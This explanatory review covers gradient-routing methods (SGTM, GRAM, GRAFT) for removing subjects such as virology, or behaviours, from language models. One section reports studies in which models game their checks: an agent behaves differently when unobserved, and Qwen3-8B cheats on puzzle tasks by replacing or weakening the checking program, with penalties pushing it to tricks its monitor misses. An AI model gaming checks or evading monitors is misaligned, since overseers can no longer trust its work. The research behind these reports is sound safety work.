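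The split also depended on a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. Without the penalty or routing, an autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 still encoded the digits 0 to 4 well enough for a decoder to rebuild them with an error of 0.08. A model may therefore be able to handle something that was left out of its training data.

The next experiment used a language model with 28 million weights and a set of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. The researchers added 64 neurons to the MLP block in each of five layers and trained the model from scratch. The more typical a word was of tree stories, the more strongly they routed it to the new neurons. Then they deleted the new neurons and repaired some of the damage by fine-tuning on 64 other stories.

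The edited model handled oak trees poorly, as intended, but the deletion also damaged other stories. In one sample about a girl helping a boy, the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". Loss on ordinary stories rose as more text was routed. When every tree story was labeled, filtering them out before training was the removal method that best withstood fine-tuning on tree stories. Gradient routing removed more than filtering if some labels were missing.

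Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on a hazardous subject, virology, in a larger model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. After the team briefly fine-tuned the model on web text and two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the effect extended beyond the labelled words. The team gives no figures for a filtered model of this size, so the experiment is not evidence that either routing or filtering is better.

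### Absorption

In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single number in the hidden state. After training, that number was also linked to "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Colorado", and changing it made the model write about California and other states. The researchers call this absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the reserved region, and those features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

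The tiny network shows how this could happen. Suppose an unlabelled virology example arrives after the routed update. The output is now 1.13, so the error is −0.87 rather than −1, and G changes less than it would have without the routed update. R also accounts for a slightly larger share of the change, because its outgoing weight has grown. If labelled examples had already trained R until the output reached 2, the unlabelled example would not change any weights.

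Absorption requires R to be active when the model trains on the unlabelled example. With R off, the output would be 0.5 and the error −1.5, and G would learn the virology by itself. This may explain the poor results of DEMix, an older design that Cloud and colleagues tested on the tree stories. DEMix uses separate MLP blocks for labelled text and other text, and never runs both together. Deleting the tree block made the model worse at tree stories only when every tree story had a label.

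Absorption matters because nobody can label a whole pretraining corpus without mistakes. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model trains on it. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from the paper should end up in weights that the developer will delete. Roland and colleagues tested this with their removable modules in models with 800 million weights, leaving half the training data unlabelled. They measured the compute ratio, the share of its training compute that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. On the subjects the models were supposed to lack, the ratio was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. They attribute the lower ratio with modules to absorption but didn't test this directly.

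### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in the original method, which masks a neuron's output rather than its weights. In the tiny network, the mask blocks the gradient on its way back through G, so a stays at 1. But b lies between G and the final output, so the gradient reaches b before it reaches the mask, and b rises to 0.6. Deleting R would then leave an output of 0.60 instead of 0.50. In a deep network, the mask also stops the gradient from reaching the layers below, which disturbs their training.

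Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes the whole gradient as usual and then sets it to zero for every weight outside the reserved region, in all layers. The reserved region is small. In each layer it has 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. SGTM treats three groups of text differently:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that change |
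|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Off | All except the reserved weights |

The last group gives the model practice at working without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

SGTM has to begin while the model is still learning the subject, because masking keeps new knowledge out of the other weights but doesn't remove what they already hold. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same masking rule to a model that had finished pretraining, and the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after deletion.

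#### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide a chosen share of the language labels. For the main comparisons with filtering, they also adjusted the output scores before measuring the loss, so that a model couldn't appear to lack this ability merely because it gave Spanish words extremely low probabilities.

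Filtering got worse quickly when it missed even a little Spanish, while SGTM held up much better. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. Its English was worse, at about the level the imperfectly filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

With 20% unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. The output scores were not adjusted for this measurement, so it may understate how much Spanish remained. The percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That is encouraging, but these models are all tiny, and extending the trend to commercial models would be a guess.

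The team also varied how much Spanish the labels missed and how much English they mislabelled as Spanish. When the labels missed any Spanish, SGTM generally removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did, with the clearest advantage when the labels caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. The SGTM model's English was worse than the filtered model's across most of the range of error rates.

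Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly new, unmasked stories would change each set of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish they seemed to learn. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. They took these measurements on a finished model trained with perfect labels, so they didn't observe absorption during training with missing labels.

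#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, the team trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and each article had only one label, so an article filed under medicine could still contain plenty of biology. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

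The table gives compute ratios calculated from the paper's figures, which Shilov and colleagues estimated from curves fitted to ordinary models of four sizes. A useful method should score near 1 or higher in the first two columns and near 0 in the third.

| Method | General topics | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 1.10 | 0.93 | About 0.05 |
| Strict filter | 1.15 | 0.33 | About 0.04 |
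| SGTM | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The paper reports SGTM's penalty on general topics as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The gap between SGTM and filtering is larger than that, because the filtered models were trained on more text about other topics in the time saved on biology.

These results make a weaker case for SGTM than the Spanish experiment does. The weak filter had already removed nearly all the measured biology, while keeping far more medicine and chemistry. The paper emphasises that SGTM had forgotten more biology at any given level of general performance, but this comparison uses filtered models that hadn't finished training. Its authors acknowledge that filtering might be good enough in this setting. They expect SGTM to matter more for larger models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. Their models were too small to test this with WMDP.

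#### Bringing the biology back

Shilov and colleagues next fine-tuned each model on an even mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

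SGTM took seven times as many steps as RMU, an unlearning method that alters a finished model. This is good evidence that SGTM does more than hide the biology, though it did no better than strict filtering.

Some of SGTM's resistance might be due to its being a weaker model. To check, the team repeated the test on filtered models from earlier in training, when their general performance matched SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

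#### A deletion is easier than a switch

A provider might want to keep the reserved weights and turn them on for approved biologists. The main version of SGTM is poorly suited to this. Even with the reserved weights on, its compute ratio for biology was only 0.15, because training on biology articles could update only a small part of the network.

Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which biology text could also change the embeddings and the outgoing weights of every MLP neuron. The ratio rose to 0.70 with the reserved weights on, but it also rose from 0.01 to 0.12 with them off, meaning that more biology capability remained outside the reserved weights.

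### Routing cheating instead of knowledge

Gradient routing can also confine a behaviour, which is harder to filter out because the model produces its own training examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Cloud and colleagues tried routing on an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to reach the diamond, but they could see which of the two it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when they were able to see.

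An agent penalised for observed visits to the ghost learned to avoid it when observed and to visit it otherwise if it was closer than the diamond. The routed agent received the same reward for reaching either one, but had one block of weights for diamonds and another for ghosts. When the researchers could see which one it reached, they updated only the matching block, and after training they removed the ghost block. With 5% of squares under observation, the routed agent did about as well as the other agents did with 30%. However, the penalised agent learned to behave differently when unobserved only late in training, so stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap.

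*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that cheat on their tasks. Its method, GRAFT, works after pretraining. It freezes the original model and adds two small adapters, one to keep and one to remove. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training updates only the removable adapter, by twice the usual amount. Other attempts update both. Flagging an attempt never lowers its reward, so training does not reward the model for fooling the monitor. Part of the training runs with the removable adapter off, to prepare the other to work alone.

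In the main test, Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return each answer with the program that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the program with one that always passed, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor recognised only the first of these. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the program and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

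With GRAFT, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Without the removable adapter, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its puzzle-solving rate was also 16 or 19 percentage points higher than at the start, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The low cheating rate depended on the routing, since a version with the same adapters but no routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one adapter was removed.

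This success doesn't depend on absorption. The model had found one easy way to cheat and training gave it little incentive to find others, so the unflagged tricks hardly appeared. Six toy tasks with a model of 135 million weights are more informative, because unflagged cheating continued throughout in some of them. In one, the model earned extra reward for padding its answers with words such as "actually", and the monitor didn't detect "indeed". Training with penalties produced a model that used "indeed" constantly. GRAFT removed both flagged and unflagged padding, though across the six tasks it often did worse than penalties at the intended task. It also failed badly in a variant of an addition task where Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor could and couldn't detect, with the final model cheating about 60% of the time.

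They also fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents at work. Half the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did so on none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on records with all the cheating filtered out. Without such a prompt, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and those with adapters but no routing solved more tasks. Each result comes from a single training run. The paper also notes that developers may not want a model that won't cheat even when asked.

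Unlabelled cheating made up a large part of that training data, so something kept the remaining adapter from learning much of it. Ward and colleagues separate two explanations that the earlier account of absorption combined. Once the removable adapter makes cheating likely, an unlabelled cheat leaves little error to learn from. The removable adapter may also take a larger share of whatever weight change remains. They looked for the second effect in toy tasks and didn't find the strong separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported. The evidence that routing can cope with missing labels is stronger than the evidence for why it does.

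The monitors in these reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which penalties backfire. They haven't tested a language model as the monitor, which is what a large developer would probably use. Routing also can't help a model that cheats on every attempt, because it never produces an honest solution for the remaining adapter to learn from. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, so it gives the model no added incentive to try one.

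## Training one model with several modules that can be switched off

SGTM prepares a model for a single deletion, and the weights it reserves perform too poorly to be worth switching back on. A provider that serves virologists, security researchers and the general public from one model needs a separate module for each subject. Each module must work well when it is on, and little of its knowledge can remain in the model when it is off.

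### One expert for each kind of text

Giving each kind of text its own part of the model is an older idea than gradient routing. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the MLP block in every layer with eight equal-sized blocks called experts. Each expert belonged to one source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. A document's source determined which expert processed it, so the model didn't need to learn a router. All eight sources shared the attention blocks and embeddings.

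Switching off an expert had much of the effect of leaving its text out of training. In the smallest model, switching off the legal expert raised perplexity on court opinions from 8.9 to 20.9. A model trained from scratch without court opinions scored 22.7. Averaged over the eight sources, perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for the retrained models. But Gururangan and colleagues warn that switching off an expert does not guarantee forgetting, because the shared attention blocks and embeddings had learned from every source. They measured only the immediate effect and did not try to retrain the model on the missing subject.

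The eight sources were all large, and the researchers gave each expert the same amount of text. Text on hazardous subjects is much rarer. An expert that processes only virology papers can't use an MLP block trained on anything else, so it has to learn both ordinary English and virology from those papers.

### A shared core with small modules beside it

Roland and colleagues solve this problem by keeping one large MLP block that is always on and adding a small module for each special subject. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer computes

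h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the hidden state that enters the layer, E₁ is the large block and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. A virology module therefore only has to supply what the large block lacks. The core consists of the large block and everything else outside the modules, including the attention blocks, the embeddings and the output head.

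Training follows different rules for general and special text, though the core runs in every case. The table gives the rules and the settings for the main experiment, which used a model with 800 million weights.

| Training text | Module running | Weights that change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | Core | 80% of general batches |
| General | One, chosen at random | Core and that module | 20% of general batches |
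| Virology | Virology | Core and virology module | 50% of virology batches |
| Virology | Virology | Virology module only | 50% of virology batches |

Two probabilities set these percentages. *Auxiliary spread*, p_as, is the chance that the core learns from a special batch, and lowering it isolates the subject more strictly. *Core robustness*, p_cr, is the chance that a random module runs on a general batch, which trains the core to work with and without the modules.

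The core and each module also have separate optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into weight changes. Optimisers usually keep a running average of past gradients, so they can change a weight even on a step when its gradient is zero.

The core is trained on hazardous text. In the main experiment, the program drew virology batches at three times their share of the data, and the core learned from half of them. That works out to about one and a half times as much virology text as in ordinary training, so lack of exposure can't explain why the core ends up weak at virology. A likelier reason is absorption by the virology module, which runs on all of those batches.

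### Turning loss into a compute ratio

Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, because a given drop in loss takes far more training late in a run than early on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They record an ordinary model's loss on each subject at about 100 points during its training and fit a curve,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the subject. The compute ratio is the number of steps at which the curve reaches the tested model's loss, divided by the number at which it reaches the ordinary model's final loss.

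As an invented example, suppose an ordinary model's virology loss after s training steps is 20 × s^(−0.2), which gives a final loss of 2.0 at 100,000 steps. A GRAM model with the virology module off has a loss of 2.2. The ordinary model reaches that loss at (20/2.2)⁵ ≈ 62,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 62,000/100,000 = 0.62.

A forget score of about 0.6 means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model that has completed about 60% of its training, so removal is far from complete. In the example, its typical probability for the correct token is 11%, compared with 13.5% for the finished ordinary model.

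A forget score is best compared with the filtered model's score rather than with the ideal of zero. Even a perfectly filtered model scores far from zero, because it learns most of the English in a virology paper from general text. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show which words became harder to predict. In a sentence about herpes that Roland and colleagues chose as an illustration, the loss rose mainly on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammatical words. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean that a model has lost much of its specialised vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts an attacker needs.

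### Children's stories

The smallest experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They compared this model, which had 26 million weights, with five filtered models. One was trained on only the other 44 topics, and the other four were each trained on those 44 plus one of the topics that had modules.

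The table also covers DEMix, low-rank adapters (LoRA) trained on top of a filtered model, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. All scores are compute ratios. The last column gives the scores for removed topics after the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 text sequences from the missing topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
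|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every column. The gap between kept and removed topics is modest for both methods, presumably because a story about aliens uses mostly the same words as any other story. The difference is clearer in the generated text. One story opening had a boy waking to a strange whirring sound. The GRAM model continued it with a small glowing alien when the module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The model that had never trained on alien stories also produced a robot.

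DEMix scored lowest on removed topics, but it did just as badly on the topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which forces each expert to learn basic language from its own small share of the stories. This explanation fits the four topic experts but not the low score on general stories, since the general expert had 44 topics to learn from. That score may average over settings in which a small topic expert had to handle general stories alone. The test also ran one expert at a time, whereas Gururangan and colleagues let several experts contribute during use, weighting each by how likely the text was to come from that expert's source. The result is good evidence against plain DEMix for rare subjects, but a fairer test would have included this weighting.

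In other runs, the results depended heavily on the two probabilities. When p_as was 0, the core never learned from the special topics. Removed topics then scored 0.69, but general stories fell to 0.90 and kept topics to 0.88. When p_as was 1, kept topics rose to 1.04, but removed topics also rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning. The developer therefore has to give up some usefulness to gain isolation.

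Core robustness worked best between 0.4 and 0.8, where the core scored about 0.93 both with and without a module. When no module ran on general text during training, the core scored 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never learned not to interfere with general stories. When a module ran on every general batch, the core came to depend on one, and its score without modules fell to 0.79.

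Roland and colleagues also raised the number of modules from 4 to 20 while holding the special topics at a fifth of the training text. Scores stayed at about 0.9 on kept topics and about 0.88 on general stories. Scores on removed topics rose from roughly 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning, and from 0.71 to 0.84 after it. With 20 modules, a little fine-tuning therefore closed more than half of the gap between a removed topic and a kept one. Each topic also had less training text with 20 modules, so the 128 fine-tuning sequences mattered more. Without filtered models for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the rise GRAM caused.

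### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The 800-million-weight model was trained on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and computer code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four special subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private software. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core data and processed them in the same way as the papers on special subjects. Otherwise, a module that had learned how papers are laid out might have appeared to have learned its subject.

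GRAM removed subjects about as well as the filtered models, averaged over five settings (one with every module off and four with a single module on). In a summary published in July 2026, Roland and colleagues report that it did better than filtering on the subjects it kept. They suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, whereas each filtered model is trained on at most one. GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology with the virology module on. An operator can also set the multiplier between 0 and 1. The subject's score rises steadily with the multiplier, while the score on general text stays near 1.

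In an abstract presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Roland and colleagues reported a compute ratio of 30% for removed subjects on similar data. This is far below the scores for the stories, as one would expect of subjects with their own vocabulary, but the abstract describes an earlier version of the method, called GR-MoE.

The relearning test used 512 sequences from a removed subject, about 1.3% of that subject's training text. The researchers repeated them up to 200 times during fine-tuning and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

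### Sixteen profiles from one training run

A capability profile is the set of capabilities left on in one setting of the switches. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 profiles: one with every module off, four with one module on, six with two, four with three, and one with all four.

These combinations are useful only if the modules don't interfere with one another. The model scored the same on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with several labelled subjects' modules running together. That is encouraging, but the published results cover only six of the sixteen profiles and none with two or three modules on. Vanagas and colleagues, who gate a model's ordinary weights instead of adding modules, found that restrictions that were harmless on their own could damage fluency and general ability when combined.

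The five filtered models together needed five training runs and five times as many stored weights as an ordinary model, while GRAM needed only one run. Each training step takes slightly more compute with the extra modules, so GRAM was trained on less text to keep the total compute equal to that of an ordinary model. Its four modules have 49.2 million weights each and make the stored model about a quarter larger, but with one subject's module switched on, GRAM uses only about 6% more weights than the ordinary model.

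GRAM has no such advantage over adapters, since training them on one filtered model costs about as much as training GRAM.

### From 50 million to five billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights, with about 20 training tokens per weight and 1% as much special text as general text. To limit the amount of training, they compared GRAM with only one filtered model at each size, whose training data included virology but not the other three subjects.

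GRAM's scores stayed close to the filtered model's throughout, apart from one result at the largest size. As the models grew, the scores for removed subjects fell further below those of an ordinary model. The researchers suggest that a small model spends most of its training on general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model goes on to learn more that is specific to the subject, so removing the subject takes away more.

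This trend is promising for a method meant for very large models, but it concerns relative scores, and anyone setting a safety limit cares about absolute ones. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models still scored higher than the smaller ones on the removed subjects. With its virology module off, a five-billion-weight model can fall further behind its ordinary counterpart than a small model does and still score higher on virology than the small model with its module on.

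Removed subjects also became harder to recover through fine-tuning as the models grew, partly because of how the test was designed. The fine-tuning sample stayed at about half a million tokens, which was more than a fifth of the training text for one subject in the model with 50 million weights, but about 0.2% of it in the model with five billion. An attacker with more data would probably recover more, from filtered models as well as from GRAM.

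The exception came at five billion weights, where GRAM with its virology module on did better at virology than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in the training program. To save memory, such programs split a large batch into small ones, add up their gradients, and then update the weights once. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches for one update followed the same routing rule. This weakened the modules, for reasons the researchers have not fully confirmed. To compensate, they drew the special texts three or four times as often as those texts' share of the data. At five billion weights, they mixed the rules within each update and kept every module's gradients separate. The modules then no longer needed the extra text, but the researchers had left it in.

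They tested this explanation on a model with 200 million weights, without the extra text. The new procedure raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed subjects at about 0.7. This supports their explanation, although they ran each version only once. The anomaly affects what the model keeps, so it doesn't suggest that switching off fails in larger models. But because of it, the largest model, which they also ran only once, doesn't cleanly continue the trend.

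### Modules compared with adapters

The strongest and simplest alternative to GRAM is to train an ordinary model on general text only, freeze it, and then train a low-rank adapter for each special subject. Roland and colleagues gave each adapter as many weights as a GRAM module and the same total training compute.

If the labels are accurate, detaching every adapter leaves exactly the filtered model, so nobody needs to show separately that the removal worked. The developer can also add an adapter for a new subject later, whereas with GRAM the developer has to list the subjects before pretraining starts.

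At 800 million weights, GRAM and LoRA adapters did about equally well on general text, kept subjects, removed subjects and relearning, and both stayed close to filtering as the models grew. According to the abstract of the earlier version, GRAM's predecessor preserved capabilities better than LoRA, but the later experiments don't show that advantage in the main test. In the check at 200 million weights, with the improved training procedure, GRAM scored higher on kept subjects (1.11 against 0.90) but adapters removed more (0.61 against 0.69), so the better choice depends on whether the provider cares more about preserving the kept subjects or suppressing the removed ones.

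The shape of the added weights doesn't seem to matter. In models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues trained adapters by GRAM's rules, and also trained small MLP modules on top of a frozen, filtered model. The scores depended on the training method and hardly changed with the shape.

The methods do differ when several subjects are on together. With all four adapters attached, the scores fell in every category, including general text, while GRAM's virology score held steady. This matters to a customer who works on more than one subject, such as virology and cybersecurity. A developer could train another adapter for that pair, but would then need one for every combination customers want. The paper has no clear explanation for the difference.

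The methods differ more when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, adapters and filtering both had a forget score of 0.85, while GRAM's was 0.60. GRAM updated all the weights on the unlabelled text with every module on, and the researchers switched all the modules off afterwards. GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering on general text, 0.96 against 0.99.

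This is the best argument for GRAM, but the experiment was narrower than the result suggests. According to the paper's appendix, these runs used models with 400 million weights rather than 800 million, and GRAM did well only after the researchers shrank each module from 10% to 1.25% of the main block's width. They reported results only with every module off, so it is unknown whether modules trained this way would still serve approved virologists well, or whether the virology module had also learned cybersecurity. The labels were also missing from a fixed half of the data regardless of content, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as unusual documents or indirect descriptions. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

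They also caution that their tests favour adapters, because the special subjects were small and the models were trained on each text only about once. Earlier research suggests that low-rank adapters run short of capacity when they have to learn much more. If so, the gap would be wider for a subject that takes up as much of the training data as cybersecurity does in a commercial model.

A later comparison on a different task also found little difference in usefulness. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) froze a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model and added private experts, which only authorised requests could reach, to two of its layers. They trained these experts to use software tools. On an outside test, the model used tools correctly in 72.0% of cases with the private experts and 70.7% with an adapter of almost the same size, up from 50.7% for the original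 model. On another test, which they opened only once, the private experts made no clear difference.

Huang and Singh found that the private experts switched off more reliably than the adapter. For unauthorised requests, the experts never ran, while the adapter's weights ran 1,225 times, about 0.04% as often as for authorised ones. This probably reflects how they programmed the adapter's switch rather than a weakness of adapters in general, but it is a reason to check which weights actually run instead of trusting a setting. Huang and Singh do not claim to remove knowledge, since the frozen public model may already have the same skills.

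Adapters on a filtered model are the easier choice for a provider that has reliable labels and whose customers each need a single subject. GRAM's extra complexity is easier to justify when customers need combinations of subjects or when the labels have gaps.

### What stands between GRAM and a commercial model

Overlap between wanted and unwanted skills is as much a problem for GRAM as for filtering, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that separating them cleanly may sometimes be impossible. A capable model might also work out some missing facts from related ones it still has.

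Nobody has shown what happens to the modules in post-training. Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning could strengthen the separation or weaken it. A developer would also have to decide which modules to leave on during this stage. The core might pick up specialized knowledge from the training conversations if all the modules are on, or change so much that they no longer work with it if all are off. Ward and colleagues showed that gradient routing can work during reinforcement learning by using adapters to isolate cheating, but their models had no subject modules from pretraining to preserve.

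GRAM's scores all come from next-token loss, which usually predicts how well a model does on practical tasks. These scores don't show whether a model with its virology module switched off can still answer dangerous questions or help with a laboratory procedure, or whether the results hold for models far larger than five billion parameters.

GRAM also complicates the engineering of large training runs, which are already spread over thousands of chips, by adding routing rules, separate optimisers and extra settings. A detail of the training program can easily distort the result, as the trouble with small batches shows. Roland and colleagues expect that leading developers may prefer to avoid this complexity.

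Anthropic said in July 2026 that GRAM was not in production, and no developer appears to have announced production use since. However, there is already demand for different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme.

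## Moving knowledge into removable experts in a model already trained

To use GRAM, a developer has to choose the subjects and label the data before pretraining, but many developers already have a finished model that learned virology along with everything else. If that model is a mixture of experts, it consists largely of small, separate blocks. The developer could delete the blocks that held the virology if there were only a few of them, but blocks rarely divide the work by subject unless somebody trains them to.

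### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, in place of one large one. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 in each of its 40 layers. In each layer, only eight of them process a given token, along with a shared expert that always runs, so the model uses only about three billion of its 35 billion weights per token. All tokens share the attention blocks and embeddings, as in other language models.

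The router chooses the experts. It holds one row of numbers for each expert, multiplies that row entry by entry with the token's hidden state x, and adds up the results to get a score, rᵢ. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where gᵢ = e^(rᵢ) / Σ e^(rⱼ)

Both sums cover only the selected experts. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. An operator can switch off the first by setting its score to minus infinity, but the router then selects the second and third, again with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The switched-off expert is therefore replaced, unlike a switched-off GRAM module. How much capability the model loses depends on whether the replacement can do the same job.

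Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, n Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. With four experts and one chosen per token, the loss is 1 if each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and 4 if one expert gets them all with probability 1.

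### Why experts rarely match subjects

Neither the prediction loss nor the load-balancing loss rewards the router for sending all the virology to one expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested what experts specialise in by finding the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group. In the deepest layer they tested in the open model gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. Experts do specialise somewhat by topic, but each still handles many unrelated topics.

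Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. An expert can serve two unrelated topics without confusing them, because they seldom occur together, while similar topics would interfere with each other. Load balancing may also split subjects up, because even when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the load-balancing loss pushes the router to spread the text over all the experts.

A few experts may also handle much of the processing for every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the MMLU questions into nine subject areas and compared the experts that three models used most in each. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the average overlap between two areas was about 0.87 in all three models. By default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question, which may exaggerate the overlap because multiple-choice questions tend to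 end the same way.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that each subject had experts that favoured it in every layer examined. But an expert that handles more biology than average may also handle many other things, and other experts may contain the same knowledge of biology.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) took a standard model with 128 experts per layer, kept only the 32 most relevant to a subject, and tested it on that subject's MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. The experts had specialised in features such as prepositions and punctuation, which every subject needs.

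Their alternative makes all the tokens in a document choose from the same pool of experts. During training, the program averages the router's probabilities over the document and uses the experts with the highest averages as the pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents. The program also balances the load over many documents at once, so that the balancing loss doesn't push tokens from the same document towards different experts. The experts formed groups for topics such as health and US politics without subject labels. Keeping only 32 experts then lowered performance by only about one percentage point, and keeping 16 lowered it by about three. The complete model did about as well as the standard one.

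This shows that the biology experts can work without the others, but a safety switch needs the others to do badly at biology once the biology experts are removed. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off risky subjects as a future use but didn't test it. They also trained their best model this way from the start. When they introduced the rule only in the last phase of a standard model's training, the model showed some signs of the same grouping but performed worse.

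### Experts trained on separate data

Another way to give experts distinct subjects is to train each on different data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is a method of this kind, designed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for organisations that can't share their data, such as hospitals and publishers. Each organisation trains an expert on its own computers and contributes only the weights.

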